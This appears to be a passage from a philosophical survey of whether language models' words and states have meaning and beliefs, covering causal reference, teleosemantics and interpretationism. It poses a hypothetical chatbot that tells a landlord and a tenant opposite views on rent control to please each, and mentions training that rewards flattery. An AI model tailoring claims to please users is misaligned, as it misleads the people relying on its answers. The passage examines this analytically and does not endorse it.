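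Bibliotechnism faces a harder problem when a model invents a name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, played a critical part in the Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This seems to be Robespierre, yet nobody in the training text used "Marion Starlight" to refer to him. In their second example, the things named are new too, because the model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and describes them by those names.

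If these new names refer, the training text cannot supply their reference in the usual way. Lederman and Mahowald look for other human intentions that might supply it, and find a difficulty with each:

| Whose intentions? | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| People who rate outputs during fine-tuning | Models without this training could probably do the task well enough for their words to have an equal claim to meaning |
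| The model's creators | Two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and one to measure the probability of sentences, and it would be odd if only the first model's names referred |
| The person who writes the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | A frog that croaked something like "rain" only on nights before rain would inform listeners about the next day's weather, but its croak would not be a word |

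The second row is also a problem for Wheeler, who relies on the designers' intentions. The last row challenges another of Cappelen and Dever's proposals, that the meaning of an output depends on what an interpreter could come to know from it.

A defender of causal chains could argue that the name "Marion Starlight" gets its reference from a description. Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by a description, and Koch notes that a model could in principle do the same. The description of Starlight uses expressions, such as "the French monarchy" and "the Committee of Public Safety", that already have causal chains, and together these may be enough to pick out Robespierre. But a description gives a name its reference only if someone stipulates that it does, and stipulating seems to be an intentional act. Grindrod mentions a middle position, based on Evans, on which models can use existing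 names meaningfully but cannot act as producers of a naming practice. The names in the picture would then refer to nothing until people adopted them. This is awkward because a reader who can see the picture can already check whether the model's description is correct.

An externalist who accepts Koch's substitute for intentions could also argue that a model can introduce new names. When a model draws a picture and names its parts, the drawing and the names stay in the text that it processes, and both affect what it writes next. The same happens when a coding agent creates a file, gives it a new name and opens it by that name an hour later. A short causal chain connects the file to the later uses of its name, and the computer's file system keeps the name linked to the file. If a mechanism can pass on "Peano" without an intention, it is hard to see why a mechanism could not also introduce the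 name of a file. Lederman and Mahowald suggest instead that the model may have beliefs, desires and intentions after all, if having them just means behaving in ways that they explain well.

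## Meaning fixed by what training selected for

A causal chain may lead from a bridge to a state inside a language model, but the chain does not determine when that state is wrong about the bridge. The simplest causal theory of content shows the difficulty. According to that theory, a type of state, R, represents whatever causes it:

R represents C if and only if Cs cause Rs

Suppose you see crumpled paper blowing down a street and take it for a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the simple theory cannot count this as a mistake. Because paper has now caused the state you use for cats, the theory implies that the state represents cats or crumpled paper, and that you have applied it correctly. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies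 the problem to neural networks. If an activation correlates with dogs, but a horse in poor light also triggers it, we cannot tell from the correlation alone whether the network has made an error or the activation never meant just dogs.

Teleosemantics answers the problem by holding that a state represents what evolution, learning or training selected it to carry information about.

### The frog's mistake

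When something small and dark moves across a frog's view, certain cells in its visual system fire and its tongue shoots out. The frog usually gets a fly, but it will also snap at a small pellet, and then we want to say that the frog made a mistake.

Biologists distinguish what an organ does from what it is supposed to do. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function and thumping is a side effect. A heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why we call it damaged. "Supposed to" here only describes a history and implies no obligation.

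In the same way, frogs have fly detectors today because the detectors of ancestral frogs fired at flies often enough to keep those frogs fed. A detector that fires at a pellet misrepresents it as a fly, because earlier detectors stayed in the population by firing at flies, not pellets.

Besides evolution, philosophers count conditioning as a form of selection, along with the way a developing brain keeps some neural connections and loses others. If only evolution counted, the theory could not easily explain concepts that people learn, and it could not apply to language models at all.

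### Fly, food, or small dark moving thing

Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander all developed theories of this kind, but they disagree about which part of a state's history fixes its content.

Dretske started from information. On his definition, R indicates C if, under the right background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1

A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, as long as squirrels don't ring it too. Nothing can indicate something that isn't true, so Dretske needed more than indication to explain how a representation can be wrong. He proposed that an internal state R represents a condition C if evolution or learning recruited R to indicate C and to cause some movement. After that, R can occur when C is absent, and the representation is then wrong.

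Dretske found a difficulty in his own proposal. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down toward sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A person with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. The magnets have misrepresented that water if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, and the history of the bacteria fits both descriptions. Dretske suggested that only a creature that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing has states with a definite content. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list of ways is finite, and the state could represent that list instead of the thing detected.

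Millikan determines what a signal means by looking at whatever uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped them only when there was danger, so the splash means danger, even if many splashes are false alarms. By the same reasoning, snapping fed the frog only when there was food in front of it, so the frog's state represents frog food. Critics reply that snapping also helped only when the fly carried no deadly infection and no crow was standing nearby, and that if all such conditions count, the state represents something absurdly specific.

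Neander explains what the signal represents by what triggers it. The frog's visual system cannot detect whether a thing is nutritious, and selection cannot favor a sensitivity that no frog ever had. On her theory, the signal represents something small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore perceived it correctly, even though the pellet isn't nutritious. Mistakes are still possible, since a frog with a damaged thalamus will snap at an experimenter's hand or at its own limbs. Neander limits this account to sensory states. A thought about tomorrow needs a different explanation, because tomorrow cannot have caused it.

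Paul Pietroski's example of an invented species, the kimu, separates the two theories more sharply. The kimu were color-blind until a mutation gave some of them an inner state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so each morning they climb a hill to see something red. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spread only because it kept the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, while on Neander's it means red. If someone puts a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk toward it, and Pietroski takes this as evidence that they are thinking about red and know nothing about snorf.

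Fodor concluded from the frog that selection cannot fix content at all. If flies and small dark moving things always occurred together, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that a heart's pumping and thumping also occur together, yet only the pumping caused hearts to spread. That reply works for hearts but does not settle the frog's case, because the frog got its food by detecting small dark moving things, so both the detecting and the feeding helped its detector to spread.

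| If the state represents ... | Snapping at a pellet is | Snapping at an edible beetle is |
|---|---|---|
| a fly | an error | an error |
| frog food | an error | correct |
| a small, dark, moving thing | correct | correct |

Some philosophers accept the ambiguity. David Papineau thinks that content may be indeterminate in an animal without separate beliefs and desires. Leaving a frog's thoughts vague does no harm, but the same ambiguity is more troublesome in a system that gives medical advice.

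### Two conditions for a vector to represent something

Coelho Mollo and Millière turn Harnad's symbol grounding problem into the vector grounding problem: are any of the vectors inside a language model, by themselves, about things outside language? In its final form, published in 2026, *The Vector Grounding Problem* gives two conditions under which the answer is yes:

1. The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect causal chain.
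2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

The first condition is easy to meet. People write about fires and elections because of what happens in the world, so a model trained on their text has states that carry information about fires and elections. The model gets this information through other people, but most of us also learned about enriched uranium that way, and our thoughts are still about uranium. In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a text-trained model differs substantially from animals because it depends *completely* on others.

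The first condition cannot be enough, because every effect carries information about its causes. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match in structure between a model's vectors and the world is not enough either, unless the model exploits the match and the match helps explain the model's success. Landau and Keren make a related criticism of the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", the idea that large models come to organize information in similar ways because they are all approximating one reality. They cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that accidental correlations multiply as models grow. Much of the apparent agreement between models disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for this.

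The second condition is harder to meet because pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, and a prediction can be right about the next token and wrong about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on fine-tuning. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. One common method, direct preference optimization, then adjusts the weights to reduce the quantity

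−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

In this formula, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the judges preferred and y⁻ is the one they rejected. π is the probability the model currently gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave that answer before this training. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from its earlier behavior, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to its starting probability, and the rejected one less likely.

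If the judges prefer true answers, training strengthens states that help the model produce true answers. Those states persist because they carry information about the facts, just as the frog's detector persists because it carries information about flies. A state with the function of tracking a fact can fail to track it, so a chatbot that makes things up may still have states about the world, some of which are wrong.

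Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is marginal. Pretraining produces most of a model's abilities, and he finds it odd that a brief later stage should determine whether the model has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that content and ability are separate, since some very simple animals have states with content. Biology gives them some further support. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that evolution selected for flight, but flight is no longer their function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers therefore hold that recent selection determines function. On that view, a state that pretraining built for one purpose can acquire another if fine-tuning retains it for a different reason. Defenders still have to show that fine-tuning retained a given state because it improved accuracy, and not because it made answers sound polite.

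### Board games, cameras and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that predicting text can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model can often predict more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing descriptions. This is most plausible where strict rules determine what comes next. Their main example is the network trained on Othello games. Its internal board helped it predict legal moves, so training strengthened the board. If the network encodes a black disc where there is a white one, it is wrong about the game, whichever token comes next. Coelho Mollo and Millière make no general claim about ordinary text, which follows no such strict rules.

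A model might also acquire such functions temporarily while reading a prompt. In one experiment, models learned from a few examples to match color words such as "cyan" with numerical color coordinates. The models' weights didn't change, but Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the examples defined a task with a standard of success outside language, and that the models' processing then favored activations that helped meet that standard. This is selection only in a loose sense, since it happens within a single run of the network.

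If text-trained models can meet both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, a chatbot's words can connect with the world without a camera or a body. Adding a camera or a body may not be enough either, though people often assume that sight would be. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned to match millions of photographs with captions. That training rewarded only correct matches, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that it gave CLIP's states the function of tracking anything beyond pictures and captions. Google's SayCan used a language model to break spoken requests into steps for a robot. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the body gave its states no new functions.

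Like Searle in his answer to the robot reply, Coelho Mollo and Millière think a camera is not enough for meaning, but unlike him, they think a history of selection would supply what is missing. Some newer robots have such a history, including those controlled by Google's Gemini Robotics models and Physical Intelligence's π-series. These models learn from images, language and the robot's movements together, and training strengthens some of their states because those states help the robot move things successfully.

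### A state for "safe dosage"

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, raises a challenge from within teleosemantics. It accepts that selection matters but examines more carefully what training selects for. It concludes that the states of a pretrained model represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects those states toward the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of outputs. On this account, the states do not represent the world itself at either stage.

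Suppose researchers find a state in a medical chatbot that becomes active when a text mentions a safe amount of a drug. It is active for 30 milligrams a day of an imaginary drug, and it makes the chatbot write that this dose is safe. The state might represent a pattern of words, namely that phrases such as "well tolerated" tend to appear near this dose. It might represent that the people who rate answers believe the dose to be safe. Or it might represent that the dose will not hurt the patient. While the texts, the raters and the drug all agree, these readings give the same verdict on every answer. They come apart in cases like these:

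| The state is active for 30 mg, and ... | Word patterns | Raters' beliefs | The dosage |
|---|---|---|---|
| texts and raters call 30 mg safe, but it damages the liver | correct | correct | error |
| old texts call it safe, but raters know of the damage | correct | error | error |
| texts rightly call it safe, but raters think it harmful | correct | error | correct |

Pretraining favors the first reading. In the top row's case, a model that gave "safe" a low probability would have been right about the drug but scored worse. Fine-tuning seems to favor the second reading. The formula for preference training includes prompts, answers and the judges' choices, but not the drug's actual effect on the liver. If the judges share a false belief, a state that tracks their belief earns more reward than one that tracks the drug.

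The same problem arose for the frog, and the theories that disagreed about the frog's state disagree here too. Millikan considers what had to be true for the state to bring success. If success means the raters' approval, the raters only had to believe that the dose was safe, so her theory implies that the state represents their beliefs. Neander considers what causes the state. When the chatbot reads a prescription, the words activate the state, and the writers' beliefs and the drug's effects on patients are earlier causes. If we extend her theory beyond the senses, the state could represent any of these, but not the raters' beliefs, which play no part in activating it. For the frog, Neander can say that responding to light was a means of responding to prey. To say likewise that responding to words was a means of responding to the drug, we would have to know that training selected for responding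 to the drug, which is the point in dispute.

A defender of the third reading could compare the raters to someone who trains a dog to find truffles and sometimes rewards it for digging up something she mistakes for one. We would still say the dog is looking for truffles, not for whatever its trainer believes is a truffle. This is a fair point about rewards that depend on fallible people, but the dog can smell a truffle even when its trainer is wrong, while the chatbot learned about the drug only from what people wrote.

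The challenge is weakest where the reward doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example, a model can be rewarded when its code passes tests. The internal states that survive this training are more plausibly about what the code does, although a skeptic could say they are only about passing tests. Something similar would be true of a medical chatbot if its reward depended on what later happened to patients.

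According to the conference paper, a system can be competent in worldly matters, at least where understanding is concerned, without having states that are about the world. This is plausible for the chatbot, because if the raters' beliefs about drugs are true, a state that tracks those beliefs will guide a pharmacist just as well as one that tracks the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that training on such unusual rewards might produce "alien" contents, which match no human concept. The state might then track some feature of medical writing that has no name but usually accompanies safe doses.

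### Swampman and identical copies

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined an accident in a swamp that assembles a physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks out, talks about philosophy and greets Davidson's friends, who notice no difference. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so none of his states has a function. Teleosemantics therefore implies that he has no beliefs, which many people find incredible.

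*The Vector Grounding Problem* describes a computer version of the Swampman thought experiment. Developers train one model, and the random starting weights of a second, untrained model happen to match the trained weights exactly. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, the chance of this is about one in 10 to the power of 4.8 billion if every setting is equally likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this "Swamp LLM" would represent nothing, because nothing in its past makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. But when a company copies trained weights to another computer, the copy has those weights because training selected them.

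One reply to the objection is that our intuition comes from the appearance of design. Dretske imagined that a storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old Toyota, except that the needle on its "gas gauge" does not move with the level in the "tank". The gauge cannot be broken, because nobody made it to measure anything, but we still want to say that it is. If we should give up this intuition, perhaps we should also give up the one about Swampman's thoughts.

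Millikan and Neander reply that a theory of content, like the theory that water is H₂O, describes the nature of something that really exists. Imagining a different liquid that looks like water does not refute the theory that water is H₂O. This defense is reasonable only if teleosemantics explains real cases well, and its defenders still disagree about what it implies for real cases such as the frog. The objection is also harder to answer if Swampman is conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that impression is about something. This version of the objection is weak in the case of the Swamp LLM, because few philosophers believe that language models have sensations.

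Nicholas Shea's version of the theory softens the result. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first but thinks he gains it as he acts and learns from feedback. A Swamp LLM would similarly gain content after a little fine-tuning.

Søgaard objected that two identical copies of a model could differ in whether they understand. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a related case: one model goes through pretraining and fine-tuning, while another goes through pretraining alone and by luck ends up with the same weights. In their view, the second model has only the content that pretraining can provide. Both models might write that 30 milligrams is safe, but an internal state that helped produce the sentence could be about the dose only in the first.

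Teleosemanticists can reply to Søgaard that they claim a difference only in what the two models' states represent, not in understanding. The two models have exactly the same abilities. Externalists already accept that identical twins can refer to different liquids by "water", though Søgaard's case is stranger than Twin Earth, where both twins at least refer to something they drink. Fodor argued on similar grounds that a science should classify things by what they can cause, which would put the two models' states in the same category. Teleosemanticists answer that doctors still classify a dialysis patient's failed kidneys as kidneys because of where they came from, even though they cannot filter blood. But a difference in history can't make two identical models behave differently in the same situation.

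### A theory made for frogs

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, thinks this biological account of meaning can't be carried over to language models. When a fly crosses a frog's view, it causes the frog's detector to fire, and the firing stops when the fly leaves. The frog goes hungry if the detector is wrong. What the frog represents, what selects its detectors and what it needs are therefore all in the frog's own environment. A language model learns from text, and the people who rate its answers are the ones in contact with the world. In Cojocariu's view, the model is connected to the world only through them.

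Cojocariu's main example is a group of settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. The meanings of the settlers' words soon change. "Heavy" adjusts to the weaker gravity, and "outside" becomes associated with death. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states track text about a world, not the world itself.

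The example is less damaging than it looks. A frog in a laboratory full of pellets also keeps using an old response in a new place. Teleosemantics counts this as misrepresentation, and a state must have content to misrepresent anything. A current model told in its prompt that it is on Mars will not recommend fresh air. An agent that reads a thermometer every minute has states that change with the temperature, much as the frog's states change when the fly leaves.

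Cojocariu has a stronger argument about the raters. He grants that they apply worldly standards such as factual accuracy, but the model receives only a score for a piece of text. This is the same gap as the one between the raters' beliefs and the dosage, and the argument does not depend on his view that only organisms with a history of felt encounters can connect with the world. He adds that no test in language could distinguish a system with that connection from one that had merely mastered language. If so, his view about organisms is as hard to test as Searle's.

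### Functions without a history

A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, proposes to keep explaining meaning in terms of functions, but without requiring that they come from a history of selection, as "etiological" functions do. On this view, AI systems are artifacts, and what an artifact is for depends on the people who design, deploy and use it. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its "deployment function", even if training only rewarded it for predicting tokens. A part's function is then whatever it does that contributes to this purpose.

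Parts can have functions even if the engineers don't know what the parts are. Roman concrete resists seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that stop cracks from spreading. The Romans did not know this, but according to the abstract, the minerals' function was to form those plates, because that is how they served the builders' purpose. Similarly, if the "safe dosage" state helps a pharmacy's chatbot give safe advice by carrying information about doses, it represents doses, and it misrepresents a harmful dose if it is active for that dose.

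This proposal gives a clear answer about the pharmacy's chatbot, and it suits researchers who examine networks to find out why a deployed system fails. It also gives the Swamp LLM content as soon as someone puts it to use. The drawback is that content then depends on people's purposes. If a novelist uses a copy of the same model to invent poisonings, the same state may represent something else or nothing. Searle and Harnad would call this derived meaning, and it probably does not answer the question Coelho Mollo and Millière asked. The proposal also makes it hard to assign content to any state that serves a goal the deployers do not share, such as one that training instilled by accident, because that state contributes nothing to their purpose.

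In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski suggests a more general version of teleosemantics, in which a thing means whatever it has been optimized to reflect. Biology is only one source of such optimization. This explains why a map of Paris is about Paris, although the two match each other equally well. Someone adjusted the map to fit the city, not the other way around.

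Lies are an obvious difficulty, because a person who says that the sun is green today has not chosen her words to match the sun. Demski answers that a whole community works to keep words matched to things, for instance by correcting people who say "wire" when they mean a hose. The liar's sentence gets its meaning from that effort. A chatbot's sentences could get their meaning the same way, even if its own training rewarded flattery.

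Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimized". A thing is historically optimized if some process actually shaped it to fit. It is structurally optimized if we can predict its features well by assuming that it fits, whatever its origin. Swampman's thoughts are optimized only in the structural sense, and Demski treats the choice between the two senses as largely up to us. A problem for the structural sense is that somewhere in the universe, drifting gas must briefly form the symbols "1+1=2", and the gas would then mean something. A commenter, James Diacoumis, replied that Swampman has mechanisms that produce and use signals, while the gas has neither.

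In the structural sense, the content of the "safe dosage" state depends on which assumption best predicts when the state becomes active: that it matches phrases, raters' beliefs or doses. Researchers could test these assumptions on cases like those in the table without knowing how the model acquired its weights.

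## Belief and meaning read off from patterns of behavior

We ascribe beliefs and desires to other people without examining their brains or evolutionary history. If a woman on her way to the station looks at her watch and starts to run, we conclude that she wants to catch a train and believes it is about to leave. Interpretationists hold that having beliefs and desires is just behaving in ways best explained by ascribing them.

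Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot about rent control, and it answers that rent control does more harm than good. An hour later a tenant asks the same chatbot, and it says the opposite. Each answer looks sincere to someone who reads only that conversation. An interpretationist has to decide which of these claims, if any, the chatbot believes, and what counts as "the chatbot".

### Davidson, Lewis and Dennett

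Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who begins without knowing what a speaker's words mean or what the speaker believes, but who can find out which sentences the speaker accepts and in what circumstances. This evidence is hard to use, because people accept a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. In one of Davidson's examples, a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, a similar kind of boat, but more likely he uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch.

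The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about things in plain view. Davidson called this the principle of charity. If someone accepts a sentence when it is raining nearby and rejects it otherwise, the interpreter can infer that the sentence probably means that it is raining. Words therefore get their meaning from the same overall interpretation that assigns beliefs. The causes of a speaker's sentences matter too, which helps explain why Davidson denied that Swampman's words meant anything.

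David Lewis gave the interpreter more to work with: all the physical facts about a man named Karl. The interpreter has to find the beliefs, desires and meanings that make the best sense of him. Karl's beliefs should be reasonable given his evidence, and his actions should be reasonable given his beliefs and desires. Lewis used decision theory to make the second requirement precise. The expected value of an action a is

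V(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

where the sum runs over possible states of the world, P(s) is how strongly Karl believes that s is the actual state, and U(a, s) is how much he wants the result of doing a in that state. A good interpretation chooses P and U so that what Karl does has the highest expected value among his options. Many choices of P and U will fit any single action. The chatbot's answer to the landlord fits a belief that rent control is harmful together with a desire to be truthful, but it fits a desire to please landlords equally well. Its answer to the tenant makes a desire to please whoever is asking more plausible.

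Daniel Dennett tried to explain how such ascriptions can be true and not just convenient. We can predict a chess program's moves from the physics of its circuits, which he called the physical stance, or from what its designers built it to do, the design stance. It is usually easier to ask what a player who wanted to win would do, which is the intentional stance. Dennett thought this works because behavior contains real patterns. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. One small shape, the glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who spots a glider on an otherwise empty grid can predict where it will be in 400 steps without computing any of the squares. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows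 a description of the data that is shorter than the "bit map", a record of every element. Beliefs and desires are real in the same way if ascribing them lets us predict behavior that we could never work out from physics.

### What the interpreter may look at

Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds in Davidson and Dennett the bold conjecture that our best judgments about what someone believes always match what that person really believes. The best judgments are those of an ideal interpreter, and the conjecture is incomplete until we say what evidence this interpreter has.

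If an interpreter ascribes beliefs from behavior alone, including what the system would do in other situations, then two systems that always behave alike have the same beliefs. Blockhead, an imaginary lookup table, would believe as much as the people it imitates. If the interpreter can use all the physical facts, as Lewis allowed, they can open the machine, find the table and refuse to ascribe any beliefs. For a chatbot, the physical facts include its weights, its activations and how developers trained it.

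Neither version of interpretationism requires a particular inner structure, whereas functional role theory requires an internal state for the concept "vehicle", with suitable causes and effects. An interpreter who can see the activations may use them to choose between two interpretations, but need not find a separate state for each belief. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, recommends distinguishing the beliefs that people ascribe to each other in everyday life from the inner states that some cognitive scientists also call beliefs. If he is right, failing to find an inner state about rent control would not by itself show that the chatbot has no opinion on it.

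### Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence

In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein look first for internal representations and then for stable dispositions to act. They draw five conditions on representation from rival theories. A state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognizable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and exist because of some selection process.

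The Othello network is their main example for the first two conditions, but they also cite models trained on ordinary text. Probes recovered the locations of cities and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2. GPT-3 did well on a test of structure that used grids of zeros containing a single 1. After seeing examples that covered only north and east, it could also identify when the 1 was to the south or west. To test reasoning, researchers gave GPT-4 stories about improvised objects, such as a bundle of cloth on a stick that someone uses to wipe up water, and asked whether the object was a mop. GPT-4's answers, like people's, depended more on how the object was built and used than on what anyone had intended. Training provides the selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error.

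In an experiment that comes closer to showing belief, researchers trained transformers on the outputs of a process with hidden states and found that the activations encoded the probability of each hidden state given the outputs so far. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust representations, though they note failures such as models that learn "A is B" but cannot answer questions about "B is A".

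Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, so internal representations alone are not enough to show that a model has beliefs. According to Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore look for actions that serve goals. They do not think it matters that most chatbots only produce text, since a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires.

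Some of their evidence comes from economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT made higher offers after playing the other role, while a later version's offers did not change. Coding agents provide better evidence. They divide a task into parts, run tests, revise their work when a test fails, and often write out a plan and follow it. The invented names that Lederman and Mahowald describe also count as evidence of beliefs and intentions if interpretationism is true.

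Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate over agents for three reasons. Users set the goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training and instructions can pull an agent in different directions. The first reason is weak, since employees also pursue goals that others have set. Forgetting doesn't seem to rule out belief either, since people with severe amnesia still believe things. Some products also now save notes between sessions. Conflicting influences are a bigger problem, because they may leave no consistent set of desires to ascribe to the agent.

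This is part of what they consider the most serious threat, instability, which means that small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one opposes rent control and another supports it. Or there may be a single agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that does not believe everything it tells the landlord and the tenant. We could compare these explanations by having the landlord announce that he has changed his mind. An agent with its own opinion should sometimes argue with him, while one that only wants to please should change sides too.

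Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence that models have stable dispositions inconclusive and ask for more tests across different prompts. They expect faster progress for representationalists, who think belief requires internal states that play the roles of beliefs, because researchers can inspect all of a model's activations, while behavioral evidence is more limited for models than for people. Behavioral evidence is better for models in one respect, since researchers can return a model to the same point in a conversation a thousand times and ask a different question each time, which they cannot do with a person.

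### Quasi-beliefs and conversation threads

Most philosophers deny that behaving like a believer is enough for belief. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, introduces terms for discussing such behavior without settling that dispute. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the definitions, which amount to this:

- To have a *quasi-belief* that p is to be "behaviorally interpretable as believing that p", given a suitable way of interpreting behavior.
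- To have a *quasi-desire* for something is to be interpretable, in the same way, as desiring it.

Interpretationists offer the same condition as a theory of what belief is. Chalmers uses it only to define "quasi-belief", so he leaves open whether a system with quasi-beliefs also has real beliefs, any other mental states or consciousness. People have quasi-beliefs too, so "quasi" does not mean "fake". The condition is easy enough to meet that a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of an apartment. The term is still useful because two programmers can agree that a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and expect it to choose Linux libraries, even if they disagree about whether it believes anything.

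Chalmers replies to the worry about instability that a core of consistent behavior is enough for many quasi-beliefs, even if a model has none on topics where it is inconsistent. But we have to know which thing's consistency to check. He considers four candidates:

| Candidate | Chalmers's view |
|---|---|
| The model, meaning its weights | Weights are numbers and do nothing until hardware runs them |
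| A hardware instance | One machine serves many conversations, and one conversation can move between machines |
| A virtual instance, which is one model running on a series of machines | A product can switch models during a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing |
| A thread | This is the best candidate |

A thread is a series of running instances linked by memory. One instance succeeds another if the system sends it the conversation so far, including the latest input and output, as context. Each instance belongs to the thread only while it is processing a step of that conversation. The landlord and the tenant are therefore talking to different threads. One thread has the quasi-belief that rent control does more harm than good and the other has the opposite quasi-belief, but neither contradicts itself.

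Congdon doubts that threads have this much unity. Software could switch between two companies' models at each token, and he expects the answer would still be coherent, so he thinks a thread lasts for one token at most. He also points out that a prompt telling the model to act as a villain reverses its quasi-beliefs at once, so he thinks "belief" is a poor word for what is really a context-dependent prediction.

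Chalmers could accept the alternating models, because on his account memory links the steps regardless of which hardware or weights carry them out. The villain example is a better objection to anyone who infers quasi-beliefs from single sentences. But an interpreter who has seen the whole conversation knows that the user asked for a villain, so the simplest interpretation may be that the thread has kept its opinions and now quasi-desires to play the role.

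The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that a person talking with a language model has a lasting conversation partner. As Keeling and Street report, he argues that one step of the conversation may be processed in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, with only a written record connecting them. A patient who sees a new doctor at every visit does not have one continuous doctor just because each reads the last one's notes. Keeling and Street answer that doctors differ in their memories and habits, while two copies of a model do not. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, including memories, the comparison would no longer support Birch.

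### From answering questions to having a mind

Whereas Goldstein and Levinstein start from theories of belief and check whether models satisfy them, Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They defend these descriptions as literally true. They then add the plausible premises that answering a question implies knowing something, that knowledge implies belief, and that action implies intention. From these they conclude that sophisticated models have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

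Cappelen and Dever treat behavior as evidence of a mind, without claiming that having a mind consists in behaving a certain way. They also reject objections that begin "it is just a next-token predictor", and compare models' mistakes with human ones. The two answers about rent control cannot both express knowledge, since they cannot both be true. But inconsistent answers do not rule out beliefs, since people who tell each dinner guest what they want to hear still have beliefs.

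The argument's weak point is its first step. If answering requires knowledge, then anyone who doubts that the chatbot knows anything has the same reason to doubt that it answers questions in that sense. A parking machine that displays the price of an hour also "answers" a question, and nobody infers that it has a mind. Cappelen and Dever need a reason to think that a chatbot's answers are more like a person's than like the machine's. The obvious reason is that the chatbot behaves flexibly across many topics, which raises the question of stability again.

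*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two strategies for arguing that models have no mental states. One appeals to the models' failures. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, we suspect that she memorized the answers. Likewise, a model that fails when someone rewords a problem may never have had the ability it seemed to have. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning but point out that a failure can have other causes. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. People also make predictable mistakes, such as answering "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's.

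The other strategy appeals to how models came to behave as they do, for example by learning to predict human text. This is a reason to doubt a model's descriptions of its feelings, since it has learned from countless human descriptions. But concluding that a system trained this way cannot have beliefs commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Grzankowski and colleagues recommend ascribing knowledge, beliefs and desires to models unless there is a specific reason not to, and being much more cautious about consciousness. There is such a reason in the rent control case, because comparing the two conversations shows that the answers follow the users' interests.

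### Playing roles

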